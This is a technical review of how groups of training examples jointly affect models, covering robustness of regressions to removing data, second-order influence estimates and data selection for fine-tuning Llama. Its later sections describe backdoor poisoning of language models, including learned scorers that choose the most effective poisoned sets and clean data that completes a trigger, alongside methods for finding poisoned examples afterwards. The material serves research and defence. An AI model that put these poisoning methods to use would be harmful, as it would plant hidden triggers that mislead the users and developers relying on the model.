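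When a group of points lies far from the rest of the data, adding up the exact effects of removing each point alone fails to predict the effect of removing them all, because of amplification. Huang and colleagues prove this for an extreme case, in which two neighbouring points move away from the rest of the data together. The sum of their single effects approaches zero, while their joint effect approaches the difference between a slope of 1 and the slope of the remaining data.

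Greedy selection with exact effects passed every test, and Huang and colleagues found contrived examples on which it failed but no realistic ones. The Mongolian trial doesn't contradict this, because a method passes these tests if it finds any set within the 1% limit that reverses the sign, even if a much smaller set would do. An attacker who wants to remove as few points as possible, or an analyst who wants to know the exact minimum, needs a stricter test.

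On simulated data with 75,000 examples and 50 features, computing influence scores took 0.03 seconds, computing the exact effect of removing each point alone took 0.05 seconds, and greedy selection took 76 seconds. Huang and colleagues note that the additive methods tended to fail when some examples had extreme leverage, which a simple plot of the data would reveal.

### Proving that no small set is enough

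Like any attack, a search for influential examples gives only an upper limit on the number of removals needed. Freund and Hopkins found published studies that treated this limit as a minimum. One study, on incarceration rates in the American South, used influence scores and reported that reversing its result would require removing at least 19% of the data. Freund and Hopkins reversed it by removing less than 6%. Another study, on whether dictatorships exaggerate their economic growth, reported a minimum of 5%, but Freund and Hopkins reversed its result by removing about 3%.

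They also solved some simple cases exactly, including a regression on a single yes-or-no treatment. The treatment's coefficient is the difference between the average outcomes of the treated and untreated groups. To lower it, the adversary removes the highest outcomes from the treated group and the lowest from the untreated group, and only has to work out how many to remove from each. But for most regressions with more than two or three features, their methods couldn't rule out even very small sets.

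Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, made such proofs practical for larger regressions. They split the effect of removing k examples into the sum of the influence scores and a correction for everything the sum leaves out. Top-k selection gives the exact maximum of the sum. For the correction, they calculate a limit that no set of k examples can exceed:

|correction| ≤ M₁M₂ / (1 − M₃).

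M₁ limits the combined size of the removed examples' contributions to the gradient. M₂ limits how much the removals can change the curvature that affects the chosen coefficient, and M₃ limits the share of the curvature they can remove in any direction. The bound applies if M₃ is below 1. If the largest possible sum plus the largest possible correction is smaller than the coefficient, no removal of k examples can reverse its sign.

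Calculating the three limits exactly would require another hard search over sets. Rubinstein and Hopkins instead select the k most favourable partners for each example separately, even though a real set would have to use the same partners for all its members. The resulting limits can be too high but never too low.

Features that record a category, such as a country, need special treatment because removing every record from one country would leave no data for estimating that country's coefficient, and M₃ would reach 1. A second algorithm, OHARE, therefore subtracts each category's average first and counts the removals in each category.

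The table shows OHARE's results for regressions from three economic studies.

| Regression | Records | Smallest set found | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorships and growth | 3,895 | 110 | 29 |
| Cash transfers, most fragile | 4,543 | 5 | 5 |
| Cash transfers, least fragile | 10,368 | 555 | 178 |
| Oregon health insurance, most fragile | 21,881 | 72 | 21 |

For the most fragile cash-transfer regression, the smallest set found matches the proven lower bound, so the exact minimum is five removals. In the other rows, the smallest set found is three to four times the lower bound. Either the search missed a smaller set or the bound is too low, and we can't tell which from these numbers. Rubinstein and Hopkins also constructed a data set in which removing a small set reverses the sign but greedy selection finds only much larger sets, so a large gap can come from the search rather than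 the bound.

### Why some regressions are fragile

*Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (Azar, Feldman and Nadler, 2025) proves that removing a small fraction of the examples from a well-behaved data set barely changes the coefficients, even if an adversary chooses which ones. A data set is well-behaved if its examples are independent, extreme values are rare, and every combination of features has non-negligible spread. However, an adversary who can remove a fixed percentage of the data can change the coefficients substantially, no matter how large the data set is.

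The fragile studies don't meet these conditions. In the cash-transfer data, many of the influential records have outcomes 5 or 10 standard deviations above the average, and some more than 20. In the growth data, the influential records come from a few countries and years, so they are not independent. In *Testing Most Influential Sets*, Konrad and Kuschnig (2025) turn this kind of comparison into a statistical test. They find the most influential set in each of many blocks of the data, use the results to estimate how large an effect chance alone would produce, and check whether the observed effect is larger.

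Using the Huber loss can increase the number of removals needed to reverse a result. This loss grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, which limits the pull of extreme outcomes. With it, Azar and colleagues needed roughly two to six times as many removals to reverse the cash-transfer results, and over 50% more for the growth study. The Huber loss limits the effect of large errors but not of high leverage, so it offers less protection against the removal of a distant group that the line already fits well.

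## Second-order influence estimates for groups of training examples

Logistic regression and neural networks have no exact formula for the effect of removing a group of examples, so an analyst must either retrain the model or estimate the interactions between examples. The usual influence score relies on two linear approximations, one for how removal shifts the trained parameters and one for how that shift changes the target, such as the loss on a test input. Extending the parameter approximation to second order gives different interactions from extending the target approximation.

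### How well summed influence scores work

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested summed per-point influence scores on groups so large that the approximation should have failed. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets, including hospital records, spam emails and handwritten digits. For each dataset they formed 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. They chose most groups so that the examples had similar features, similar gradients or a shared category. They then retrained the model without each group.

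The summed scores ranked the groups well. Their rank correlation with the measured effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, where 1 means the rankings agree completely. But the predicted effects were often far from the real ones and usually too small, except for groups whose removal was predicted to lower the test loss. The scores also ranked naturally occurring groups well. On a language dataset written by crowdworkers, the correlation was 0.77 to 0.86 when each group contained one worker's examples.

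An attacker choosing which of several data suppliers to compromise could therefore choose well using summed scores. Searching all possible sets is harder, because even if the summed scores are badly wrong for only a few sets, the best set may be among them. Koh and colleagues constructed data on which the summed score has the wrong sign, and showed that it can be zero for a group with a large effect.

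### Two sources of error

To find out where the error comes from, Koh and colleagues used a more expensive estimate called a Newton step. Let g_S and H_S be the summed gradients and Hessians of the removed examples, and H the Hessian of the average loss over all N examples. The Newton step estimates the parameter shift as

δ ≈ (NH − H_S)⁻¹ g_S,

while influence functions use (NH)⁻¹ g_S. The Newton step therefore takes into account that the removed examples no longer hold the parameters in place. It closely matched retraining on most of the datasets where Koh and colleagues tried it, so second derivatives contain most of what summed influence misses. They split the gap between the two estimates into a part from the removed curvature H_S, a part from the curvature of the target, and a remainder from higher derivatives.

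A one-parameter model shows how the two main parts combine. Suppose the training losses have a total curvature of 10, and an attacker removes two examples that each have a gradient of 1 and a curvature of 2. Influence functions predict a shift of 2/10 = 0.20, but removing the examples leaves a curvature of 6, so the parameter moves by 2/6 = 0.33. The table shows the predicted change in three targets, where Δ is the parameter shift.

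| Estimate | Target Δ | Target Δ + 3Δ² | Target −Δ + 3Δ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed influence | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| With second-order parameter shift | 0.28 | 0.28 | −0.28 |
| With second-order target | 0.20 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| With both | 0.28 | 0.52 | −0.04 |
| Exact | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

When the target is linear, only the parameter correction helps. When removal raises a curved loss, both corrections increase the estimate, so summed influence is far too low. In the last column, the corrections have opposite signs. Summed influence predicts that the loss will fall by 0.20, but removing both examples leaves it unchanged. This would explain the exception that Koh and colleagues found.

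### Correcting the parameter shift

Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, extended the parameter shift to second order. To see how this works, reduce the weight of the removed examples from 1 to 1 − t. If third derivatives are negligible, the shift satisfies

(NH − tH_S) δ = t g_S.

Let uᵢ = H⁻¹∇ℓ(zᵢ), and let u_S be the sum of these vectors over the group. Solving in powers of t gives

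δ = t u_S/N + t² H⁻¹H_S u_S/N² + …

Removal corresponds to t = 1. The first term gives the usual influence estimate. The second is a sum over pairs, because H_S sums the curvatures of the removed examples and u_S sums their pushes on the parameters. Removing example i takes away curvature, which lets the removal of example j move the parameters farther. Terms with i = j correct an example's own score, and the others are interactions between examples. In linear regression, this second-order estimate is the I + M approximation from the removal formula.

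Basu and colleagues also raise the weight of the remaining examples so that the total stays constant. If p is the fraction of examples removed, their estimate becomes

δ ≈ [(1 − 2p) u_S/N + H⁻¹H_S u_S/N²] / (1 − p)².

For small groups, the second-order estimate is almost the same as the summed influence. For a large random group containing a fraction p of the training examples, H_S is about pNH, and the estimate simplifies to the summed influence divided by 1 − p. This adjustment is correct because removing the group leaves only a fraction 1 − p of the original curvature.

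One test of the second-order estimate used logistic regression on handwritten digits and removed from 1.6% to 60% of the training examples. When more than 36% were removed at random, the second-order term nearly always improved the correlation with the results of retraining by more than 40%. For groups of the same digit, the improvement was at least 15% at every size. On a small neural network, neither the first-order nor the second-order estimate correlated significantly with the results of retraining.

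An attacker can't maximise the second-order estimate by ranking examples once. Basu and colleagues therefore gave each example a continuous weight and optimised all the weights together. They replaced the limit on the number of examples with a limit on the sum of the weights. On synthetic data, the groups found this way scored higher than those from top-k selection. But the comparison used the same second-order estimate that the search maximised, so it doesn't show that removing these groups would have a larger effect after retraining.

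### Correcting the target

Heo and colleagues keep the first-order parameter shift and extend the target f to second order instead. The estimated effect of removal is

change in f ≈ ∇fᵀu_S/N + u_SᵀH_f u_S/(2N²),

where H_f is the Hessian of the target with respect to the parameters. Multiplying out the second term gives the interaction of examples a and b:

b_ab ≈ u_aᵀH_f u_b/N².

If H_f is positive definite, the interaction is positive when two removals push the parameters in similar directions, as measured by H_f, and negative when they push in opposite directions. If the target curves downwards in some directions, pushes that agree along those directions make the interaction more negative.

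Heo and colleagues use this interaction term to explain why summed influence underestimates the effect of removing similar examples, citing Hu and colleagues. But the term doesn't explain the amplification that Hu and colleagues found in linear regression. Their target was a single prediction, which is linear in the coefficients, so H_f is zero and the term disappears. Removing three copies of an example, each with a leverage of 0.3, still has 21 times the effect of removing one. That amplification comes entirely from the parameter shift, which Heo and colleagues estimate only to first order.

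The explanation based on H_f can still hold for a curved target, such as the squared error of the same prediction. The right correction therefore depends partly on what the attacker wants to change. In linear and logistic regression, coefficients and raw predictions need the parameter correction, while a loss may need both corrections. In a neural network, even a raw logit can have curvature, because it generally isn't linear in the parameters.

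The term of Basu and colleagues splits into pairs, as they point out in their original derivation, although Heo and colleagues also argue that it has no comparable pairwise structure. However, the individual pairs can't be read as measures of similarity.

### Pairs with the same or different labels

For logistic regression with two categories, Heo and colleagues derived the formula

u_aᵀH_f u_b = (σ_a − y_a)(σ_b − y_b) x_aᵀM x_b, where M = H⁻¹H_f H⁻¹.

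Here x is an example's features, y is its label (0 or 1), and σ is the model's predicted probability of label 1. The last factor measures how similar the two examples are. If it is positive, the labels determine the sign of the interaction.

Suppose the model gives two similar examples probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 of having label 1. If both have label 1, their errors are −0.3 and −0.4, and the product is +0.12. If the second has label 0, its error is +0.6 and the product is −0.18. The second pair reduces the loss by more than the sum of its first-order effects predicts. This fits the idea that similar examples with different labels help a model locate the boundary between categories. Heo and colleagues extended the formula to neural networks with many categories. In their image experiments, the most negative average interactions were between categories that looked alike, and the most positive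 were within a single category.

The first-order term changes sign when examples are removed instead of added, but the second-order term does not, so a positive interaction raises the loss in both cases. The same pair of examples can therefore be redundant for a developer who wants to lower the loss and synergistic for an attacker who wants to raise it.

The parameter correction also has the same sign whether the group is removed or added, so it reinforces the first-order effect of removal and weakens that of addition. Koh and colleagues note that summed influence therefore tends to overestimate the effect of adding a group. For example, if an attacker adds copies of a new example to a linear regression, and the example's leverage, measured with the existing data, is 0.3, then adding three copies has only about twice the effect of adding one.

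### Comparisons with retraining

Heo and colleagues tested their estimate on six combinations of data and model, using logistic regression, small neural networks and ResNet-9, an image classifier. The data included images, measurements of concrete strength and voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease. For each combination they formed 50 groups, usually of 400 examples that the model treated similarly. They then retrained the model from scratch without each group and measured the average change in test loss.

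Their estimate had the highest rank correlation with retraining in all six cases, up to 0.67 higher than that of summed influence. The correction of Basu and colleagues was unstable, and adding it to the new estimate either made little difference or substantially reduced the correlation. Heo and colleagues attribute this to neural network training, in which the trained parameters may not change smoothly as a group's weight changes. A second-order expansion of the parameters in that weight is then unreliable. The target loss is a smooth function of the parameters, so expanding the loss instead avoids this problem.

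The interaction term includes each example's correction to its own score, which is additive, so some of the improvement could come from reducing score error. In a group of 400 similar examples, however, the double sum has only 400 of these terms and 159,600 terms that pair different examples, so interactions probably account for most of the improvement. The tests also used only average test loss as the target. They don't show how well the method would predict the effect on a linear target, for which it can't improve on summed influence.

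### Greedy selection for a language model

The interaction term also leads to a greedy algorithm for choosing examples to add to a training set. If S is the set chosen so far, the estimated change in the loss from adding example z is

m(z | S) = −∇fᵀu_z/N + u_SᵀH_f u_z/N² + u_zᵀH_f u_z/(2N²).

At each step, the algorithm adds the example with the lowest score, then updates the middle term for the remaining examples. That term penalises examples similar to those already chosen. The algorithm keeps a running total of the vectors H_f u for the chosen examples, so each new score needs only a few inner products. The parameters, gradients and Hessians stay fixed throughout, so the algorithm greedily re-scores examples using an estimate, without retraining between steps.

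On two sets of small images, examples chosen by summed influence produced worse models than random examples. When the budget was small, nearly all the examples chosen by summed influence came from a few categories. The greedy algorithm spread its choices across categories about as evenly as random selection did, and it produced better models at every size.

Heo and colleagues then used it to choose data for fine-tuning the language model Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven tasks, every method selected 13,534 examples, or 5% of a pool of about 270,000. LESS compares gradient directions, while RDS+ and NV-Embed compare numerical representations of the text. The table gives scores on school mathematics (GSM8K), algebra problems (AQuA) and sentence completion (HellaSwag), the average over all seven tasks, and the compute used for selection.

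| Method | GSM8K | AQuA | HellaSwag | Average of seven | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 46.8 | 24.7 | 56.5 | 63.0 | – |
| Summed influence | 19.4 | 20.6 | 48.7 | 57.3 | 31 |
| LESS | 41.8 | 8.8 | 62.1 | 61.2 | 315 |
| RDS+ | 58.4 | 24.7 | 52.2 | 61.1 | 23 |
| NV-Embed | 58.0 | 8.4 | 53.9 | 61.8 | 109 |
| Greedy with interactions | 52.7 | 30.9 | 63.4 | 66.9 | 31 |

The greedy algorithm beat random choice on every task and had the best score on five. It used the same starting model and gradients as summed influence, so the 9.6-point difference between the two methods comes from the second-order terms and the greedy procedure that uses them. Together they added only about 50 seconds of computation per task.

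This experiment selected helpful data, so applying its result to adversaries is an inference. An attacker who wants a model to produce a particular output also wants to minimise the loss on that output, so the same formula would apply, and avoiding redundant examples might help the attacker too. An attacker who wants to raise the model's loss would instead maximise the score, and the middle term would then favour similar examples. Heo and colleagues tested neither kind of attack. Their algorithm is also not guaranteed to find the best set and, like other greedy methods, can miss masked examples.

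### Rescaling the individual scores

Rubinstein and Hopkins rescale each influence score by dividing it by one minus the example's leverage. This corrects part of the error in the estimated parameter shift, but the scores remain additive. Rescaling is the same as taking a separate Newton step for each example and adding up the shifts. In the one-parameter example, it raises the prediction for a linear target from 0.20 to 0.25, and the remaining difference from 0.33 is additivity error.

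The correction can also change which examples top-k selection picks. Suppose two examples have influence scores of 1.0 and 0.8 and leverages of 0.1 and 0.5. Their rescaled scores are 1.11 and 1.6, so the second ranks first. If all leverages were equal, the correction would change the predicted sizes but not the ranking. Rubinstein and Hopkins suggest that leverages are often similar in real data, which would explain why Koh and colleagues found good rankings despite large errors in predicted size. On a set of cat and dog images, where leverage differed more between groups, summed influence ranked the groups incorrectly, while rescaled influence remained accurate.

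Rubinstein and Hopkins found that the original and rescaled scores were similar when they used far more examples than features or added a strong penalty on large parameters. With fewer examples or a weaker penalty, the original scores became much less accurate.

The table compares three estimates of how removing three identical training examples changes a linear regression's prediction. The estimates are in units of one copy's influence score.

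| Leverage of each copy | Summed influence | Rescaled influence | Second-order parameter shift | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.00 | 3.03 | 3.09 | 3.09 |
| 0.1 | 3.00 | 3.33 | 3.90 | 4.29 |
| 0.3 | 3.00 | 4.29 | 5.70 | 30.00 |

At a leverage of 0.3, even the second-order estimate captures less than a fifth of the effect. The exact effect is an infinite series, and the terms beyond second order shrink slowly when the copies' combined leverage is close to 1. The Newton step includes the whole series and is exact in linear regression, but it requires a new matrix inversion for every set.

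### When the Newton step is worth its cost

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, worked out how these errors grow in logistic regression when k of n training examples are removed. They assumed that each example has d features drawn from independent normal distributions, and that k and d are both much smaller than √n. The table shows the typical size of the parameter errors, multiplied by n² and omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

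| Removed set | Newton step compared with retraining | Influence compared with Newton step |
|---|---|---|
| Random | kd | √(k³d) + √(kd³) |
| Worst case | k² + kd | k² + √(kd³) |

If there are many more features (d) than removed examples (k), the Newton step is more accurate by a factor of roughly √(d/k), or about 10 when d is 100 times k. But when an adversary removes more examples than there are features, both worst-case errors grow as k², so the theorem no longer shows an advantage for the Newton step.

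For worst-case sets, rescaled influence is nearly as accurate as the Newton step. For large random sets it underestimates the effect, so Rubinstein and Hopkins multiply the sum by n/(n − k). This equals the factor 1/(1 − p) in Basu and colleagues' estimate for a random group. Because the factor is the same for every set of size k, it improves the predicted size of the effect without changing which set top-k selection picks.

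These results don't rule out large interactions in real data. With independent normal features, tight clusters and duplicates are very unlikely, so an adversary is unlikely to find any to remove. The earlier work's accuracy guarantee for rescaled influence also assumes that any two examples constrain the fit in mostly different directions. If several examples are identical and each has a leverage of 0.3, the guarantee covers removing only one of them.

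Rubinstein and Hopkins also tested whether rescaling helps detect poisoned data. They added a mislabelled copy of a test image to a set of truck and car images, then estimated how much removing that copy would change the model's prediction for the test image. Rescaled scores came much closer to the real change than ordinary influence scores, which tended to underestimate it. Rubinstein and Hopkins don't expect rescaling to be a secure general defence, and the table shows one way it could fail. If an attacker inserted three copies with a leverage of 0.3, each would have a rescaled score of only 1.43, but removing all three would have an effect of 30.

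### Adjusting the weights within a group

*Groups Don't Move as One*, by Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), returns to the parameter shift and applies a correction to neural networks as well. A summed score near zero can mean that every example in the group has little effect, or that large effects in opposite directions cancel. Choi and colleagues distinguished these cases by measuring the variance of the individual scores. They found that groups with higher variance tended to have larger errors in their summed influence estimates.

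The method divides the group into clusters with similar estimated effects on the parameters. It then recalculates how far the parameters should move in each cluster's direction, after subtracting the removed examples' curvature. With only one cluster, this can change the length of the predicted shift but not its direction. If the shift could take any direction, the calculation would give a Newton step with an approximate Hessian, so using clusters gives a restricted version of that step that requires less computation.

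The new estimate predicted changes in test loss better than summed influence on logistic regression, a small neural network and ResNet-9. But Choi and colleagues chose the removed groups at random and compared the estimate with a reference model that includes penalties for moving the parameters or outputs too far from their original values. So the results don't show how well the method predicts the change in test loss after ordinary retraining when an adversary has chosen the group.

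Another approach is to learn group effects from training runs. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces AirRep, which converts each example into a list of numbers and scores how well it matches a test input. When AirRep combines the scores of a set, it gives more weight to strong matches. To train AirRep, the researchers fine-tuned a small language model on 10,000 different subsets of 1,000 examples and ranked the subsets using the resulting losses. On four collections of instructions for language models, AirRep's average accuracy score was 26.2, compared with 18.5 for the best method that adds up gradient-based scores.

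AirRep's non-additive set score is a weighted average of the individual scores, with weights that depend only on those scores. Two pairs with the same individual scores get the same set score, even when one pair consists of duplicates and the other of complementary examples. If two examples each score zero, so does the pair. AirRep can therefore learn that a few strong matches matter more than many weak ones, but it can't detect masking or distinguish synergy from redundancy when the individual scores are the same.

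## Poisoned training sets for language models and the search for them afterwards

Muhamed and colleagues retrained thousands of models, rather than predicting the effects of retraining with influence scores, to find out how much an attacker gains by choosing poisoned examples well. They studied backdoors, in which an attacker adds a few examples to the data used to fine-tune a language model. The model then gives an output of the attacker's choice whenever a request contains a certain cue, called the trigger, and otherwise behaves normally.

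Experiments in three such settings with LLaMA-3-8B varied only which examples were poisoned, keeping the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples fixed. The attack success rate on new requests ranged from 3% to 80%.

### Strong examples and strong sets

In one setting, the four examples with the strongest individual effects together reached 49%. Greedy re-scoring, which fine-tuned a new model for every possible addition at each step, found a different four that reached 76%. Four copies of the best example produced 0%.

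The greedy set had a success rate of 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. In a larger version of the experiments, attacks with up to four examples all failed, and success then rose sharply. Purely additive effects could also produce this sharp rise, which Muhamed and colleagues call "direct evidence of set interactions". Suppose each example pushes the model one unit towards the attacker's output, and the attack succeeds on a test request once the total push exceeds that request's threshold. If 33% of requests have thresholds between 2 and 3, and another 43% have thresholds between 3 and 4, the success rate goes from 0% to 33% to 76% without any interaction. Only a continuous measure, such as the loss at each step, could show how much of the rise is synergy.

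Comparisons between sets of equal size are better evidence. If effects added up on some underlying scale, four copies of the best example would be at least as strong as the four best different examples, and those four would be at least as strong as any other four. Both predictions failed. The gap between 49% and 76% could still have an additive explanation, since different examples may work on different requests, so a varied set may flip more of them. But that hardly explains why four copies of the best example flip no requests, a result that points to strong redundancy.

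Greedy re-scoring also missed better sets. In a setting with only two poisoned examples, it paired the best single example with every other candidate, and the best of these pairs reached 61%. Another search found a pair that reached 74% and probably doesn't include the best single example.

### Learning to score whole sets

The other search used a learned set scorer, a small model that takes all the poisoned examples in a set and predicts the loss after fine-tuning. It is trained on sets for which that loss is already known. The attacker uses it to rank untested sets, then fine-tunes on a few of the top-ranked ones and keeps the best.

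The table compares the methods' success rates, in percent, when each could fine-tune and test 1,500 models. The additive method tested the 1,500 sets with the highest summed scores.

| Setting | Poisoned examples | Additive score | Random sets, best found | Set scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 58 | 39 | 72 |
| Second | 5 | 68 | 76 | 92 |
| Third | 2 | 41 | 52 | 67 |
| Average | – | 56 | 56 | 77 |

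On average, the additive score was no better than random sampling. The set scorer's results come from the best of several search variants in each setting, which favours it somewhat. A single variant used throughout would average about 72% or 73%, still well ahead.

The additive scores were also inaccurate for single examples, so interactions may not explain the whole difference. Muhamed and colleagues compared the rankings from TRAK, a gradient-based influence score, with the measured effect of each example alone. The rank correlations were 0.52, 0.23 and −0.17 in the three settings. In the third, only 3 of TRAK's top 100 examples were among the 100 that worked best alone, when chance would give about 12.

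Results from a simpler scorer also suggest that score error matters a great deal. This scorer is a linear regression on the average of the examples' internal representations in the language model, so for sets of a fixed size it is equivalent to scoring each example and adding up the scores. Trained on about 500 measured sets, it picked slightly stronger sets than the full-text scorer in two of the three settings and slightly weaker ones in the third. In the first setting, its ten highest-ranked sets had an average loss of 0.322, compared with 0.329 for the full-text scorer, 0.861 for random choice and 0.296 for the best possible ten.

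An additive score can therefore work well if fitted to the results of whole sets, because each example's score then includes its average interaction with the examples it appeared with. But this test ranked only 300 random sets, and interactions may matter more among the rare, very strong sets that an attacker wants. In the setting with two poisoned examples, adding measures of similarity between examples improved the linear scorer the most.

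### When a higher score means a weaker attack

Searching harder for a high additive score can make an attack less successful. Muhamed and colleagues enlarged the candidate pool from 900 to 50,000 in a test with a smaller language model and two poisoned examples. The TRAK scores of the selected sets rose, but the attack's success rate fell from 36% to 16%. When they used the learned set scorer instead, the success rate rose from 60% to 68%.

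A larger pool contains more examples that TRAK overrates, and selecting the highest scores favours them. A larger pool also contains more near-duplicates, so the top examples may be more redundant. A test with sets of nine examples suggests that redundancy can cause most of the loss in success rate. Choosing by TRAK score alone succeeded 3% to 6% of the time at every pool size, while the best version that also penalised similarity reached 76%. In another setting the penalty helped less, with a success rate of 49% at best, compared with 69% for the set scorer.

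The learned scorer has the same weakness. When the search optimized too hard against the scorer, predicted strength kept rising while actual success fell to single digits. Fine-tuning on the shortlisted sets guards against this, just as running the classifier on each swap guards against bad gradient predictions in pixel attacks.

### Random sets understate the worst case

Evaluators often measure a model's vulnerability by poisoning a random set of examples. In the full-scale versions of the three settings, random sets averaged success rates of 20%, 29% and 34%, while the sets found with the learned scorer reached 80%, 69% and 58%. An evaluator who tested only random sets could greatly overestimate how many poisoned examples an attacker needs.

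Testing more random sets helps, but strong ones can be rare. In an experiment with a shopping agent, half of 750 random pairs of poisoned examples had a success rate of zero, and only about 5% had a rate above 66%. Five random pairs would have a 77% chance of including none from that top 5%. The best random pair reached 84%, and the learned scorer found one that reached 91%.

Evaluators should therefore report how many sets they tested and how they chose them, along with the best result. They should also vary the training procedure. Doubling the clean data reduced success to 0% when every training step used all the data, but with small random batches, the same poisoned sets reached up to 71% in individual runs. Muhamed and colleagues didn't test their sets against active defences, so the figures show how strong an attack can be when there are none.

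### Clean data can complete an attack

Poisoned examples can also interact with the clean data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a language model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to teach it to show a harmless trait only when a request contained a trigger. The model never showed the trait. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same task, it showed the trait in 72% of responses to requests with the trigger and in none without it. The clean examples alone did not produce the trait, so the full 72 percentage points come from the interaction between the two groups.

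Their explanation is that the task and the trigger always occur together in the poisoned data, so the model can't tell which one goes with the trait. It favours the task, which is the more prominent feature. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, leaving the trigger as the better explanation. In a simple regression model, the share of the trait that the trigger brings out is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c)),

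where nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures from 0 to 1 how similar their tasks are. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean examples.

The effect also occurred in a small classifier of handwritten digits. Adding clean examples of the digits that had been poisoned raised the backdoor's success rate on other digits from 9.8% to 60.5%. Adding the same number of examples of those other digits instead lowered it to 6.2%, so extra data alone did not produce the increase.

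A defender who tests a suspicious batch of data alone could therefore find it harmless and still get a backdoor after mixing it with other data. Doubling the clean data can also stop an attack. The two results are compatible because clean data can either provide the contrast that the model needs to learn the trigger or dilute a backdoor that the model would have learned anyway.

### Why removing one example reveals nothing

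Once someone notices a backdoor, the defender must find the training examples that caused it. One approach is to look for examples whose removal would weaken the wrong prediction. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, tried this on a training set of 49,970 small images, 20 of them poisoned. Only 2 of the 20 were among the 190 images with the highest influence scores. This is far better than chance, but deleting all 190 would still leave 18 poisoned images.

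Lin and colleagues measured the effects of individual images, including every poisoned one, by retraining the network without each in turn. Many of the poisoned images had effects almost as small as those of clean images, so better influence estimates wouldn't have solved the problem.

In a similar experiment with 50 poisoned images, removing up to half of the training data at random had no effect on the backdoor. The remaining poisoned images were enough to maintain it, so removing any one of them from the full set would change almost nothing, an effect called masking. Because the images are redundant when the attacker adds them, their removal is synergistic, meaning that removing all of them together has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

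### Training on random subsets

Lin and colleagues instead looked for examples that matter when much of the other data is missing. They trained models on random subsets of different sizes and estimated how much, on average, adding each example to a subset strengthens the wrong prediction.

Suppose a backdoor works only if the training subset contains at least 10 of 20 poisoned examples. Adding one of them makes a difference only if the subset already contains exactly 9 of the other 19. The table shows how often this happens.

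| Share of the data in the subset | Chance that one more poisoned example activates the backdoor |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.005 |
| 40% | 0.146 |
| 60% | 0.098 |
| 80% | 0.001 |
| 100% | 0 |

Across the first four sizes, each poisoned example has an average effect of about 0.06, while a clean example has none. If all sizes were equally likely, the average would be the Shapley value, which is 1/20 here.

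The method estimates these averages for all examples at once with LASSO, a linear regression that sets most coefficients to zero. Each observation is one trained model, and the inputs record which examples it was trained on. Because few examples are poisoned, the regression requires far fewer models than there are examples. To guard against false alarms, the method also adds a dummy input for each example. The dummies don't affect the models' training, so an example counts as poisoned only if its coefficient is clearly larger than its dummy's.

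With about 2,500 models, the method found 59% of the 20 poisoned images, and 95% of the images it flagged were poisoned. Across six attacks on images and text, it found 54% to 100% of the poisoned examples or sources, and 95% to 100% of those it flagged were poisoned. The method needs subsets of different sizes. When every subset contained about half of the data, it found only 3% of the 50 poisoned images, probably because the backdoor almost always worked at that size.

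The method still gives each example a single additive score. It succeeds where removing one example at a time fails because it measures each example's effect in sets that contain only some of the others, much as the linear set scorer learned from whole sets. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) also fits linear models to random training subsets, but uses them to find the feature with the strongest effect and the examples that share it.

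Training a large language model thousands of times is rarely practical. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) notes that even scoring the influence of each example is infeasible for code models fine-tuned on millions of snippets, so it matches malicious completions to training data by their behaviour. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) compares internal representations instead. In tests on 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 5% of them poisoned, this method identified poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision, while gradient-based scores did poorly. Similarity can find a redundant example that removing one example at a time would miss, but it doesn't show how many examples the defender must remove.

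Per-point scores can work in easier cases. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021), every score tested, when averaged over 20 models, found 100 poisoned handwritten digits. On a harder data set, only three scores found the poisoned examples. All three compare gradients, which can reveal that an example pushes the model towards the wrong label even if other examples would do the same without it.

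### What Δ-Influence adds

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, start from one test image that the backdoor affects. They give the image a different label and blur, rotate or recolour it, then measure how each training example's influence changes:

Δ = influence on the altered image − influence on the original image.

The influence falls sharply under nearly every alteration for poisoned examples, but usually changes less or in no consistent direction for clean ones. The method flags an example if the fall is large enough in almost all altered versions.

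Changing the label may help because, when the network gives the wrong label with 99% confidence, the loss for that label has a gradient close to zero, so all influence scores are small. With another label, the loss and its gradient are large, and examples that support the wrong prediction stand out. The tests fit this explanation. Changing only the label found at least 97% of the poisoned images for two of the three attacks on CIFAR-10, while changing only the picture found 26% and 69%. Making both changes reduced false alarms.

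Li and colleagues tested the method by removing all flagged examples at once and retraining. This brought the attack's success rate below 5% in all six combinations of attack and data, while the best competing methods did so in three. But most of the flagged images were false alarms, as only 2% to 37% were poisoned. *TraceGuard* (2026) also tests its detector by group removal, and compares this with removing the same number of examples at random.

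Removing the group matters because poisoned examples are rarely equally important. In *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023), removing up to about 60% of the poisoned images barely changed the attack's success rate if they were the ones the network had learned most reliably. Li and colleagues found an extreme case with an attack that leaves labels unchanged. Their method detected only 19.4% of the poisoned images, about 97 of 500, but removing the images it flagged ended the attack. Removing the other 80.6% instead left the success rate at 100%.

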